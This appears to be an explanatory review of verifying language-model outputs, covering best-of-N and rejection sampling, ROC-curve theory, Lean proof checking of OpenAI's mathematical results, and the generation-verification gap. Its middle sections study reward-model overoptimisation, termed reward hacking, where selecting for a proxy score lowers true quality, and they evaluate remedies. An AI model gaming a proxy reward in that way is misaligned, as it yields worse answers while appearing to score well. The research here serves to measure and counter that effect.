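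The reward models gave higher scores to all of the larger model's answers, right and wrong. A higher threshold compensates for that, but a unit test only passes or fails a program, so it has no threshold to raise. Setting the threshold also requires some labelled correct answers from the new generator. This comparison covers only two models from one family, so it is weaker evidence than the 17-model comparison on HumanEval.

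### How the ROC curve determines accuracy

A stricter threshold lowers f, but it also lowers τ because the verifier rejects more correct answers. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots τ against f for every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the verifier rejects everything, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything.

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a given question, accuracy at every sampling budget depends only on the generator's solve rate and the verifier's ROC curve. Two verifiers with the same curve therefore give the same accuracy, even if one is a small reward model and the other is a large language model that reasons at length.

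Rejection sampling, an alternative to best-of-N, draws candidates one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. If a candidate passes with probability s, and both passes and is correct with probability a, then rejection sampling draws 1/s candidates on average and its accuracy is a/s, the verifier's precision. A stricter threshold usually gives better answers but needs more samples.

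In the earlier example, with p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, rejection sampling is right 69% of the time and needs 3.8 candidates on average. Best-of-N with the same accept-or-reject verifier and four candidates is right only 49% of the time. In 30% of runs the verifier accepts none of the four, and best-of-N has to return a rejected candidate, which is correct less than 3% of the time. Rejection sampling keeps sampling in those runs, but its average stays below four candidates because it stops early in others, including after the first candidate 26% of the time.

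Dorner and colleagues prove that when the verifier's ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N with the same average number of candidates. A concave curve gets flatter from left to right, so a higher-scoring candidate is always at least as likely to be correct as a lower-scoring one. With such a curve, the accuracy of best-of-N also never falls as N grows. When the highest scores go to wrong answers, the curve is not concave, and a larger N can lower accuracy.

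With rejection sampling, the developer controls the number of samples only indirectly, through the threshold, and one hard question can require a great many. Drawing candidates one after another also takes longer than drawing them all at once. Best-of-N uses a fixed number of samples and runs easily in parallel, which may explain why it is used more.

### Results at small N don't predict the ceiling

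The two procedures converge on the same accuracy as the budget grows. That accuracy depends on the slope of the ROC curve at the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that almost nothing passes. This slope is the ratio τ/f for the highest scores, and multiplying it by p/(1 − p) gives the odds that the final answer is correct. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, accuracy approaches 100%.

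With few samples, accuracy depends less on the highest-scoring end of the ROC curve. For best-of-2, accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where p is the chance that a sample is correct and A is the chance that a correct candidate scores higher than a wrong one. A equals the area under the whole ROC curve, so it contains little information about the few highest scores.

Suppose two verifiers both accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones at a moderate threshold, and behave identically at every looser threshold. At stricter thresholds, verifier A rejects equal fractions of the correct and wrong answers it accepted at the moderate one. Verifier B can be set to accept 60% of correct answers but only 1% of wrong ones. If each sample has a 20% chance of being correct (p = 0.2), rejection sampling with either verifier reaches 69% accuracy using 3.8 samples on average. A larger budget doesn't improve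 accuracy with A, but B reaches 94% with about 8 samples.

Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at small sampling budgets, however precisely measured, usually doesn't determine accuracy at large ones. The same measurements could come from a verifier that brings no further gain or from one that eventually reaches 100% accuracy. If the verifier's ROC curve need not be concave, accuracy could also fall to zero. A pilot with a few candidates per question therefore can't show whether hundreds would be worthwhile, unless it also measures how often the top-scoring answers are wrong.

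They tested the theory with models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, which wrote the answers and scored them from 0 to 10 after reasoning. They drew 1,000 responses to each of a handful of questions, estimated the ROC curves, and used them to predict accuracy. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. On one GSM8K question answered by Qwen3-1.7B, the verifiers performed almost identically with up to three candidates and then diverged.

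The pattern also appeared over the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B as the verifier. Rejection sampling did better at small budgets, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, the two verifiers gave the same accuracy at small budgets, but a gap opened as the budget grew. These experiments used small generators and mostly easy questions. The theorems don't depend on model size, but the eventual accuracy gap between two current verifiers would have to be measured.

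The theory also requires a separate ROC curve for each question, and a curve pooled over many questions can make the verifier look better than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that a correct patch outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different issues, but only 75% of the time when both were for the same issue. The verifier gave higher scores to patches for easy issues, which doesn't help it choose between two patches for the same issue.

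The top-scoring candidate is better than an average accepted one on some tasks and worse on others. Iyengar compared them on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using scores from Weaver, a method that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, depending on N, while choosing among answers that language-model judges accepted gave about 81%. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, choosing the highest score gave about 43%, while using a single judge call per candidate gave 46% to 49%.

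*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this work by combining the verifier's ROC curve with a measure of how well the generator covers good answers. Together, these determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible policy, both at a finite budget and as the budget grows without limit.

### Proof checkers

Formal proofs come closest to avoiding the ceiling. A proof checker such as Lean's tests every step, so f is close to zero for the formal statement. With f = 0, precision is 100% and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − τp)^N. If the checker also accepts every correct proof (τ = 1), this equals coverage.

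If a checker never accepts a wrong proof, rejecting a correct one, for example because the checker runs out of time, only increases the number of samples needed. When each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, a 90% chance of success takes about 230 samples if the checker accepts every correct proof and about 460 if it accepts half of them.

A near-zero false-accept rate matters more on harder problems because fewer attempts are correct. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, a verifier that accepts every correct attempt must accept no more than about one in 9,000 wrong attempts to reach 90% precision. Expert readers are scarce and may struggle to be that reliable with long arguments. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

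In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean version of each argument. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files did not contain "sorry", the keyword for leaving a step unproved. The checker had therefore verified every step of all ten formal proofs.

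OpenAI's October 6 release was far larger, and only some of its proofs were formalized. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that many of the proofs have Lean versions and that OpenAI plans to add more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version at the time.

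Readers and models have to verify the other 58%, and their false-accept rate is unknown. Even a low rate could matter with so many attempts. If about 3,600 of the 4,000 attempts had failed and an informal check had wrongly passed 1% of those failures, 36 false results would have entered the collection. These figures are illustrative, but OpenAI warns that some of the unformalised results could contain issues.

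Within a day, on October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error was found in a proof, Techno-Science reports. It also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. A proof checker catches a sign error that breaks a step, even when a reader can miss it.

Even when Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement may not match the theorem that the manuscript claims. If the translation adds an assumption or defines a term too narrowly, Lean can correctly accept a proof of something weaker. The false-accept rate for the theorem as written in ordinary mathematical language therefore depends on whether someone has compared the two statements. Comparing them usually takes much less time than checking the whole proof, but it requires someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language. Lean also doesn't assess whether a result is new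 or important, so mathematicians still have to judge that.

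## Why can a larger N make the chosen answer worse?

Extra candidates can lower accuracy if a system returns whichever answer a reward model scores highest, but not if a verifier only accepts or rejects answers. The reward model's score, called the proxy reward, estimates how good an answer is. In experiments, a more trusted score, called the gold reward, represents true quality. Overoptimisation, or reward hacking, means selecting so strongly for a high proxy reward that the gold reward falls. It probably explains why the accuracy of Cobbe and colleagues' system fell beyond about 400 candidates.

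### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect over a wide range of N. Human ratings of that many answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the OpenAI team trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict its choices. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the candidates, a proxy chose among them, and the gold model scored the choice. As N grew, the gold score rose and then fell.

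Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the distance between the system's behaviour with selection and without it. They measured that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P₀(y) be the probability that the generator writes answer y, and P(y) the probability that best-of-N returns it. The KL divergence is the average of log(P(y)/P₀(y)) over the answers that best-of-N returns, using natural logarithms. It is zero at N = 1 and grows slowly with N:

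KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

We can derive this by ranking all possible answers by proxy score. An answer's position in the ranking, u, runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For a single sample, every value of u is equally likely, so the probability density is 1. The best of N samples has density Nu^(N−1), and the log of its ratio to the single-sample density is log N + (N − 1) log u. The average of log u over the best-of-N distribution is −1/N, which gives the formula.

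Gao and colleagues used the formula as an exact value, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound. The true KL can be much lower when the generator often repeats itself. If it can write only two answers, each half the time, best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000. The two values are close when every possible answer has a probability far below 1/N, as most long answers do. The correction doesn't affect Gao and colleagues' predictions about N, because they calculated the KL from N using the formula.

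They found that the gold reward R follows a simple curve, where d is the square root of the KL and R is zero for a single sample:

R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The αd term is the gain from selection, and the βd² term is a loss that exceeds the gain once d is large enough. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it on new runs up to N = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well.

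With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and N is about 150.

| N | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

30 samples and 1,000 samples both give 95% of the best possible gain. Since an N about five times too small or too large loses little of the gain, a developer who is unsure should choose the smaller N, which also uses less compute.

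The peak's position depends very strongly on β. With β = 0.5 the peak is at about six samples, and with β = 0.125 it is at about 24 million, far outside the range Gao and colleagues tested. A somewhat better reward model can therefore turn overoptimisation from a practical problem into one that would not appear at any feasible N. In their experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

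Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from best-of-N because its answers were already better without selection, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

The gold reward in this study comes from a model, so the experiment can't detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies, or cases where human raters prefer the wrong answer. The models are also several generations old.

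### Why the highest scores can belong to wrong answers

The gold reward can keep rising with N even when the proxy has errors. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected gold score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold score of 3. Half of the increase in proxy score is noise, which makes selection less effective, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average.

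Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, so simple noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation. They suspected that as N grows, selection finds answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may give them higher scores. This works for ordinary answers, but with thousands of candidates it favours answers that are far too long.

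For questions with right and wrong answers, the effect depends on how widely the scores of correct answers and of wrong answers spread. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong answers, so the reward model is right on average. The chance that an answer with a given score is correct equals the density of correct answers at that score divided by the density of all answers there.

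| Score | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 1.5% |

A score of 5 is four standard deviations above the mean score of correct answers but only two and a half above the mean of wrong ones, so nearly every answer with that score is wrong. If correct answers' scores also had a standard deviation of 2, three quarters of the answers scoring 5 would be correct.

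The next table gives the accuracy of best-of-N in the original example, found by numerical integration.

| N | Coverage | Accuracy of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 88% | 59% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 50% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 40% |
| 32 | almost 100% | 28% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 16% |

With two or three candidates, the top score is usually moderate, and answers with moderate scores tend to be correct. With 64, the top score usually falls in the range where most answers are wrong. The system then returns a wrong answer five times out of six, even though the pool almost certainly contains dozens of correct ones. In the terms of the previous section, this verifier's ROC curve is not concave.

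### When does accuracy turn down?

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze best-of-N by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. They assume that candidates are independent and that scores vary continuously. If the scores of correct and wrong answers are each normally distributed, then for large enough N the chosen answer almost certainly comes from the group whose scores have the larger spread, whatever the means. If the spreads are equal, it comes from the group with the higher mean. Accuracy settles between 0 and 100% only when the two groups have identical distributions.

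The condition is different for small pools. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. Combining this condition with the one for large pools gives four patterns.

| | Correct answers win at very large N | Wrong answers win at very large N |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer usually outscores a wrong one | Steady rise | Rise, then fall |
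| Wrong answer usually outscores a correct one | Fall, then rise | Steady fall |

As with ROC curves, a test with a few candidates per question reveals only the row, because the column depends on the extreme scores.

For the rise-then-fall pattern with normal scores, Yano and colleagues estimate where the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

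Here μc and μw are the mean scores of correct and wrong answers, and σc and σw are the standard deviations of those scores. In the example above, n* is e^0.5, or about 1.6, while accuracy peaks at three candidates. The formula comes from an approximation for large N, so it's rough when N is this small. Like the peak in Gao and colleagues' curve, n* is very sensitive to the reward model. If σw were 1.25 instead of 2, n* would be about 3,000.

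Even when accuracy approaches 100% as N grows, it can improve slowly. If scores are normally distributed and correct answers have the larger spread, the failure rate falls as a power of N, whereas with a perfect verifier it falls exponentially. If the spreads are equal, the failure rate falls more slowly still. For example, when the spreads are equal, half the answers are correct, and correct answers score one standard deviation higher on average, the leading approximation gives a failure rate of about 5% at N = 100 and 1.4% at N = 10,000.

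Yano and colleagues then scored the 10,000-sample pools from *Large Language Monkeys* with six reward models that rank near the top of a recent benchmark. The pools cover 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers had higher mean scores in the settings they report, but wrong answers' scores often had larger variance, and this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as N grows. Accuracy kept rising in some settings, levelled off in others, and fell in others. Overoptimisation therefore still occurs with recent reward models, though the generators in this test date from 2024 or earlier.

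*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same four patterns earlier, and covers graded as well as right-or-wrong quality. It includes a theorem that the expected gold reward of best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows, for any bounded gold reward. A small example shows that this is too general. Suppose the top 1% of answers by proxy score are good, the next 9% are bad, the next 40% are good and the bottom half are bad. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 41% of the time at N = 1, 63% at N = 3, 29% at N = 25 and 63% again at N = 100. A single turn is a reasonable assumption when quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and then falls. Methods that search for a single best N rely on this assumption.

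### Is best-of-N the wrong method?

Two theoretical papers give opposite answers on whether a different selection rule could beat best-of-N when N is well chosen. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) concludes that best-of-N is suboptimal in general, while *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) concludes that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The papers measure success differently and make different assumptions about the reward model.

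Huang and colleagues measure the expected gold reward on a fixed prompt. They assume that the reward model's squared error, averaged over the generator's ordinary answers, is some small number ε². They compare best-of-N with a better policy, meaning any other way of producing answers, and require that the generator itself sometimes writes the answers this policy prefers. A number C describes the overlap. If the better policy returns only the best twentieth of the generator's answers, in proportion to how often the generator writes them, C is 20. (They call C a coverage coefficient, which is different from the coverage of N samples.)

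Their bound on how far best-of-N falls short of the better policy has two parts. One shrinks as C/N, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the better policy's. The other grows as ε√N, even when the average error is small, because the error can be concentrated in a few answers. With ε = 0.01, the reward model could overrate one answer in a hundred by 0.1 and score the rest exactly right. A single sample is rarely an overrated answer, but a pool of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and best-of-N tends to choose it because its score is inflated.

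Choosing N to balance the two parts leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), if other factors stay fixed. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better than this in the worst case, at any N. They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about ε√C, and they construct a method that reaches this limit. At ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large as ε. Best-of-N can also achieve a shortfall proportional to ε under the stricter assumption that the better policy never makes any answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as the generator does, but that number can be enormous for long text.

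Sriraman and Block instead measure the win rate, which is how often the returned answer beats an ordinary answer from the generator, with ties counting half. They argue that this suits open-ended writing, where people compare answers and nobody observes a true numerical reward. Their measure of the reward model's error, again written ε, is how often the reward model and the true preference disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the squared error, but it doesn't change this error or the answer that best-of-N chooses.

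Their bound also has two parts. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as the generator does, so a pairwise error rate of ε adds at most about Nε to the shortfall, with a logarithmic factor in the final bound. The second part adds up how far the better policy's probability for each answer exceeds roughly N times the generator's, an excess that sampling can't easily reach. They then prove that any selection method limited to sampling and scoring does no better than this on some problem, apart from the logarithm. The proof assumes that no single answer has positive probability, which is a reasonable idealisation for long responses.

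The result depends on the measure because expected reward accounts for how bad an answer is, while win rate only counts how often one answer beats another. Suppose a system returns a slightly better answer than usual 99 times in 100 and a disastrous one the other time. Its win rate is 99%, but its expected reward may be lower than before. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare answers with large errors, which barely affect win rate. Expected reward is the better measure where the size of a mistake matters, as in software that runs unattended. Win rate is closer to what developers of a chat product measure when users choose between two responses.

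When answers are either right or wrong, the win rate and the expected reward rank systems the same way, and both papers agree that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal in theory. The dispute therefore doesn't affect most of the maths and programming results in the earlier sections. The papers also agree that best-of-N gets worse when N is too large. A developer can't compute the right N from either theorem, because the right N depends on ε and on how the generator compares with an unknown better policy.

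### Choosing when to stop

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller N. A developer can collect gold scores for a sample of answers, from people or from a stronger but more expensive model, calculate the average gold score of the selected answer at each N, and use the N with the highest average. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune does this with calculus. It converts proxy scores to percentiles u, estimates the gold score r(u) at each percentile, and finds the N at which the expected gold score stops rising:

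∫ r(u)(1 + N log u)u^(N−1) du = 0

HedgeTune doesn't need the generator's probabilities, only the pairs of scores, but these must include gold scores. Like any rule based on an average, it also uses the same N for every prompt, even though different prompts may need very different values.

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that works on each question separately and needs no labels. After each new candidate, the system fits two overlapping normal distributions to the proxy scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread, the system estimates n* and stops once it has drawn that many candidates. The rule requires at least 32 candidates because the approximation is unreliable for small pools.

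Tests of the rule used RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the reward model that overoptimised especially often. On problems where accuracy falls at large N, the rule gave higher accuracy than using the full budget and drew far fewer samples. It brought no improvement on problems where accuracy keeps rising, and in principle stopping early is the wrong choice there. The rule also can't act until it has drawn 32 candidates, which can be too late. In the earlier example with normal scores, accuracy peaks at three candidates and has dropped to 28% by 32. The rule also confuses right and wrong answers if the wrong ones have the higher mean score.

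### Choosing less greedily

Another approach, soft best-of-N, keeps a large pool but doesn't always return the top-scoring answer. It picks candidate i with probability proportional to e^(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is the candidate's proxy score and λ controls how strongly the method favours high scores. With scores of 1, 3 and 5, the top candidate is chosen 87% of the time when λ = 1 and 47% of the time when λ = 0.2. When λ = 0, all three are equally likely. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

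For a fixed λ, the output approaches a fixed target distribution as N grows, so a larger pool doesn't keep pushing the selection towards more extreme scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which uses the reciprocal of this λ, proves that the KL gap to the target shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The target has the highest expected proxy reward for its distance from the generator. Its gold reward can still be poor if λ is too large, so the developer has to tune λ instead of N.

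Khalaf and colleagues measured the benefit in an artificial test, using 60,000 responses that Pythia-1.4B, a small open model from 2023, generated for one summarisation prompt. They made the proxy agree with the gold reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. When they limited the reversal to the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best λ gave a gold reward about 10% higher than best-of-N for about 50 samples or more. The gain depends on the flaw they built into the proxy and on their using the gold reward to choose λ.

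They also ran a more realistic version, in which they trained very small proxies on the preferences of a larger reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. They applied each proxy to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Where overoptimisation appeared, a well-chosen λ kept the gold reward at its peak as N grew. Some proxies conflicted with the gold reward from the start, and for those the best setting was λ = 0, which means not using the proxy.

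Another variant, Khalaf and colleagues' best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of candidates for each prompt (one plus a Poisson variable) and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It has only one parameter to set, and if proxy scores are uniformly distributed, as they assume, its output distribution is within a KL divergence of 0.007 of the distribution that soft best-of-N also targets. It can still overoptimise, and in their experiments the gold reward falls when the average number of candidates is too high.

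The method that Huang and colleagues prove optimal for expected reward gives no weight to candidates that score below a threshold. Above the threshold, a candidate's weight is proportional to how far its score exceeds it. If the threshold is 2, a candidate scoring 5 gets three times the weight of one scoring 3, while soft best-of-N with λ = 1 would give it more than seven times the weight. The system sets the threshold from one batch of candidates, then goes through another batch and accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its weight.

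On GSM8K with the open reward model OASST, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell for several generators as N increased, while this method's did not fall. The guarantee only sets a minimum level, so performance can still start higher and decline towards it. It also doesn't guarantee that the method will beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports that the method struggled to beat that baseline for most generators and reward models.

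Sriraman and Block propose a simpler alternative, which draws N candidates and returns a random one from the top 1/M by proxy score. With 1,000 candidates and M = 20, it picks at random from the top 50. In their bound, the harmful term grows with M instead of N, so a larger pool no longer increases the risk. They prove that this rule is optimal for win rate under their assumptions, and that Huang and colleagues' method can be arbitrarily worse by that measure.

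In the example with normal scores, a random pick from the top half of a large pool is correct 63% of the time, slightly above best-of-N's peak of 59%. A random pick from the top 2% is correct only 11% of the time. Picking at random from the top scorers therefore protects against a large N, but a poor choice of M lowers accuracy just as a poor choice of N does.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

All of these rules treat two answers with the same proxy score alike. Yu and colleagues instead try to detect which high scores to distrust. They train a small second network on ordinary answers from the generator to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for each answer. The network's prediction error is small for answers like those in its training set and large for unusual ones. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy score and returns the answer with the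 highest result. Training requires prompts but no labels, and the extra check takes about as much compute as running the reward model.

They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and the OASST reward model. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K problems, but also tested it on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at 512 candidates, except in the first column of results.

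| Test set | Proxy score, at the best N | Proxy score | Penalty alone | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, best-of-N loses 7.8 points between its peak and 512 candidates. The penalty recovers all of that loss and adds almost two more points, so it beats the proxy alone at its best N, which a perfect stopping rule could only match. On the other two sets, choosing the most familiar answer without using the proxy score worked better. On BIG-Bench Hard, the proxy score did serious harm, and subtracting the penalty undid only about half of it. A developer would need some labelled answers from each new kind of task to know whether to use the proxy score at all.

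The second network works best when it doesn't predict the features too well, because a network that predicts them well even for unusual answers can no longer single those answers out. Yu and colleagues tried larger networks that predicted the features better, and accuracy at 512 candidates fell to 78% to 80%, from 81% to 82% with the smaller ones. Accuracy also fell when the network had to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's own features. It was about 75% at a penalty weight where the original method reached 81%.

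Part of the improvement may come from penalizing answers in the wrong format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the proxy ranked a long, wrong solution first of 1,000 answers. The solution didn't give its result in the format the prompt asked for, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another example, the penalty moved a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first. A simple program can also reject answers in the wrong format, without a second network. Comparing the penalty with such a program would show how much of the gain comes from detecting errors in reasoning.

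## Is checking an answer easier than producing one?

Checking an answer is easier than producing one for some tasks, but not for all. Anyone can check a filled-in sudoku in a couple of minutes by confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, while filling in the grid can take a long search with many dead ends. Multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm that the product is 8,633 is also much quicker than finding those two factors.

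P versus NP is the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most experts expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. Some answers to a problem may also be easier to check than others. In a 3SAT puzzle, the goal is to find true-or-false settings that satisfy a list of short conditions. Reading through the list is enough to check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a general method for quickly confirming that a puzzle has no solution.

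The checker also has to know the shortcut. A language model saves no computation if it checks a matrix product by redoing the whole multiplication. A faster, randomised test multiplies both sides of the equation by a random vector and compares the results. For n-by-n matrices, this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, or 30,000 instead of a million when n = 100, and a few repeats catch almost any error. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) gives matrix multiplication as an example of a task without a shortcut, but this test is one.

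In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call the advantage of checking a sudoku over solving it computational, and distinguish it from factual and aesthetic advantages. A factual advantage means recognising a correct name or date without being able to recall it. An aesthetic advantage means telling good prose from bad without being able to write good prose.

### Two quantities with the same name

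Papers use "generation–verification gap" for two different quantities:

Selection gap = coverage − accuracy of the selected answer

Verification gain = accuracy of the selected answer − accuracy of an unchecked answer

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses "generation-verification gap" to mean the selection gap, which is large when verification is poor, whereas *Mind the Gap* (2024) uses it to mean the verification gain, which is large when verification is good. Suppose a model's single answers are right 40% of the time and its coverage is 90%.

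| Verifier | Accuracy of selected answer | Selection gap | Verification gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90% | 0 points | 50 points |
| Good | 80% | 10 points | 40 points |
| No better than chance | 40% | 50 points | 0 points |
| Prefers wrong answers | 30% | 60 points | −10 points |

The two columns always add up to 50 points, the difference between coverage and single-answer accuracy. A better verifier increases the verification gain and reduces the selection gap by the same amount.

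Neither quantity depends on the verifier alone. The selection gap includes correct answers that the generator reached by guessing, which matters most on multiple-choice tests. With four options, ten random guesses include the correct one 94% of the time. On the multiple-choice benchmark GPQA, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 95.2% coverage at 100 samples for Llama 3.1 8B but only 81.0% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Since the smaller model almost certainly doesn't know more science, its answers probably vary more and so include the right option by luck more often.

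The verification gain depends on how often the generator is right, because a generator that is already 90% accurate can gain at most 10 points. It also depends on how researchers average over questions. Lu and colleagues define the gain as the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy, both calculated over a whole benchmark. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a generator solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A verifier accepts 90% of answers to easy questions and 10% of answers to hard ones, whether or not they are correct. Its accepted answers are 82% correct, against 50% for the generator, so the formula gives a gain of 32 points. But resampling each question until the verifier accepts an answer doesn't improve accuracy, because the verifier can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

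Lu and colleagues tested their formula on 144 pairs of generator and verifier, resampling up to ten times. Pairs with a larger calculated gain also improved more in practice, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. This supports using the formula to rank verifiers, but the formula could still overstate the improvement for all of them.

### Checking one's own answers and other models' answers

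*Mind the Gap* was the first paper to systematically measure the verification gain. It mainly tested base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions or reason, on their own answers. According to Lu and colleagues, it found that the gain grows with pre-training compute. It also found that models could improve by filtering their own answers on sudoku but not on factual recall.

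Some models did worse after filtering. The table shows relative gains, in percent, for the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K. In one column the model checked answers through a multiple-choice question, and in the other it wrote out its reasoning first.

| Model size (parameters) | Multiple-choice check | Check with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 2.4 | 1.0 |
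| 4 billion | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 7 billion | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| 14 billion | −6.1 | 1.8 |
| 32 billion | −2.3 | 3.1 |
| 72 billion | 4.6 | 3.4 |

The 14-billion-parameter model was better at solving these problems than at picking out its own correct solutions with a multiple-choice check. The check that used written reasoning gave a positive gain for every model except the smallest. Combining both checks still left the 14-billion-parameter model with a relative gain of −5.7%. The gain also doesn't rise steadily with size within this family.

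Lu and colleagues then compared how well models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series, on nine benchmarks. The verifiers were ordinary models prompted to reason and then give a verdict, not models trained for verification. Gains were smallest for self-verification, slightly larger within a family and largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own answers, and they accepted more of their own wrong answers.

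Part of this difference may come from the choice of generators. When a strong model checks answers from other model families, many of them come from weaker models, which have more room to improve. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 35 points for a generator that is right 40% of the time, but by about 15 points for one that is right 80% of the time. A strong model could therefore show a smaller gain on its own answers even if it judged them as accurately as other models' answers.

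How well one model verifies another's answers also seems to depend on how similar the two models are. Lu and colleagues represented the meaning of each solution as a numerical vector and measured how close two models' vectors were on the same problems. The closer they were, the more of each other's wrong answers the models accepted. Across model families, the verification gain also fell as similarity rose. A second measure of similarity, based on the probability a verifier assigns to the generator's text, showed the same pattern.

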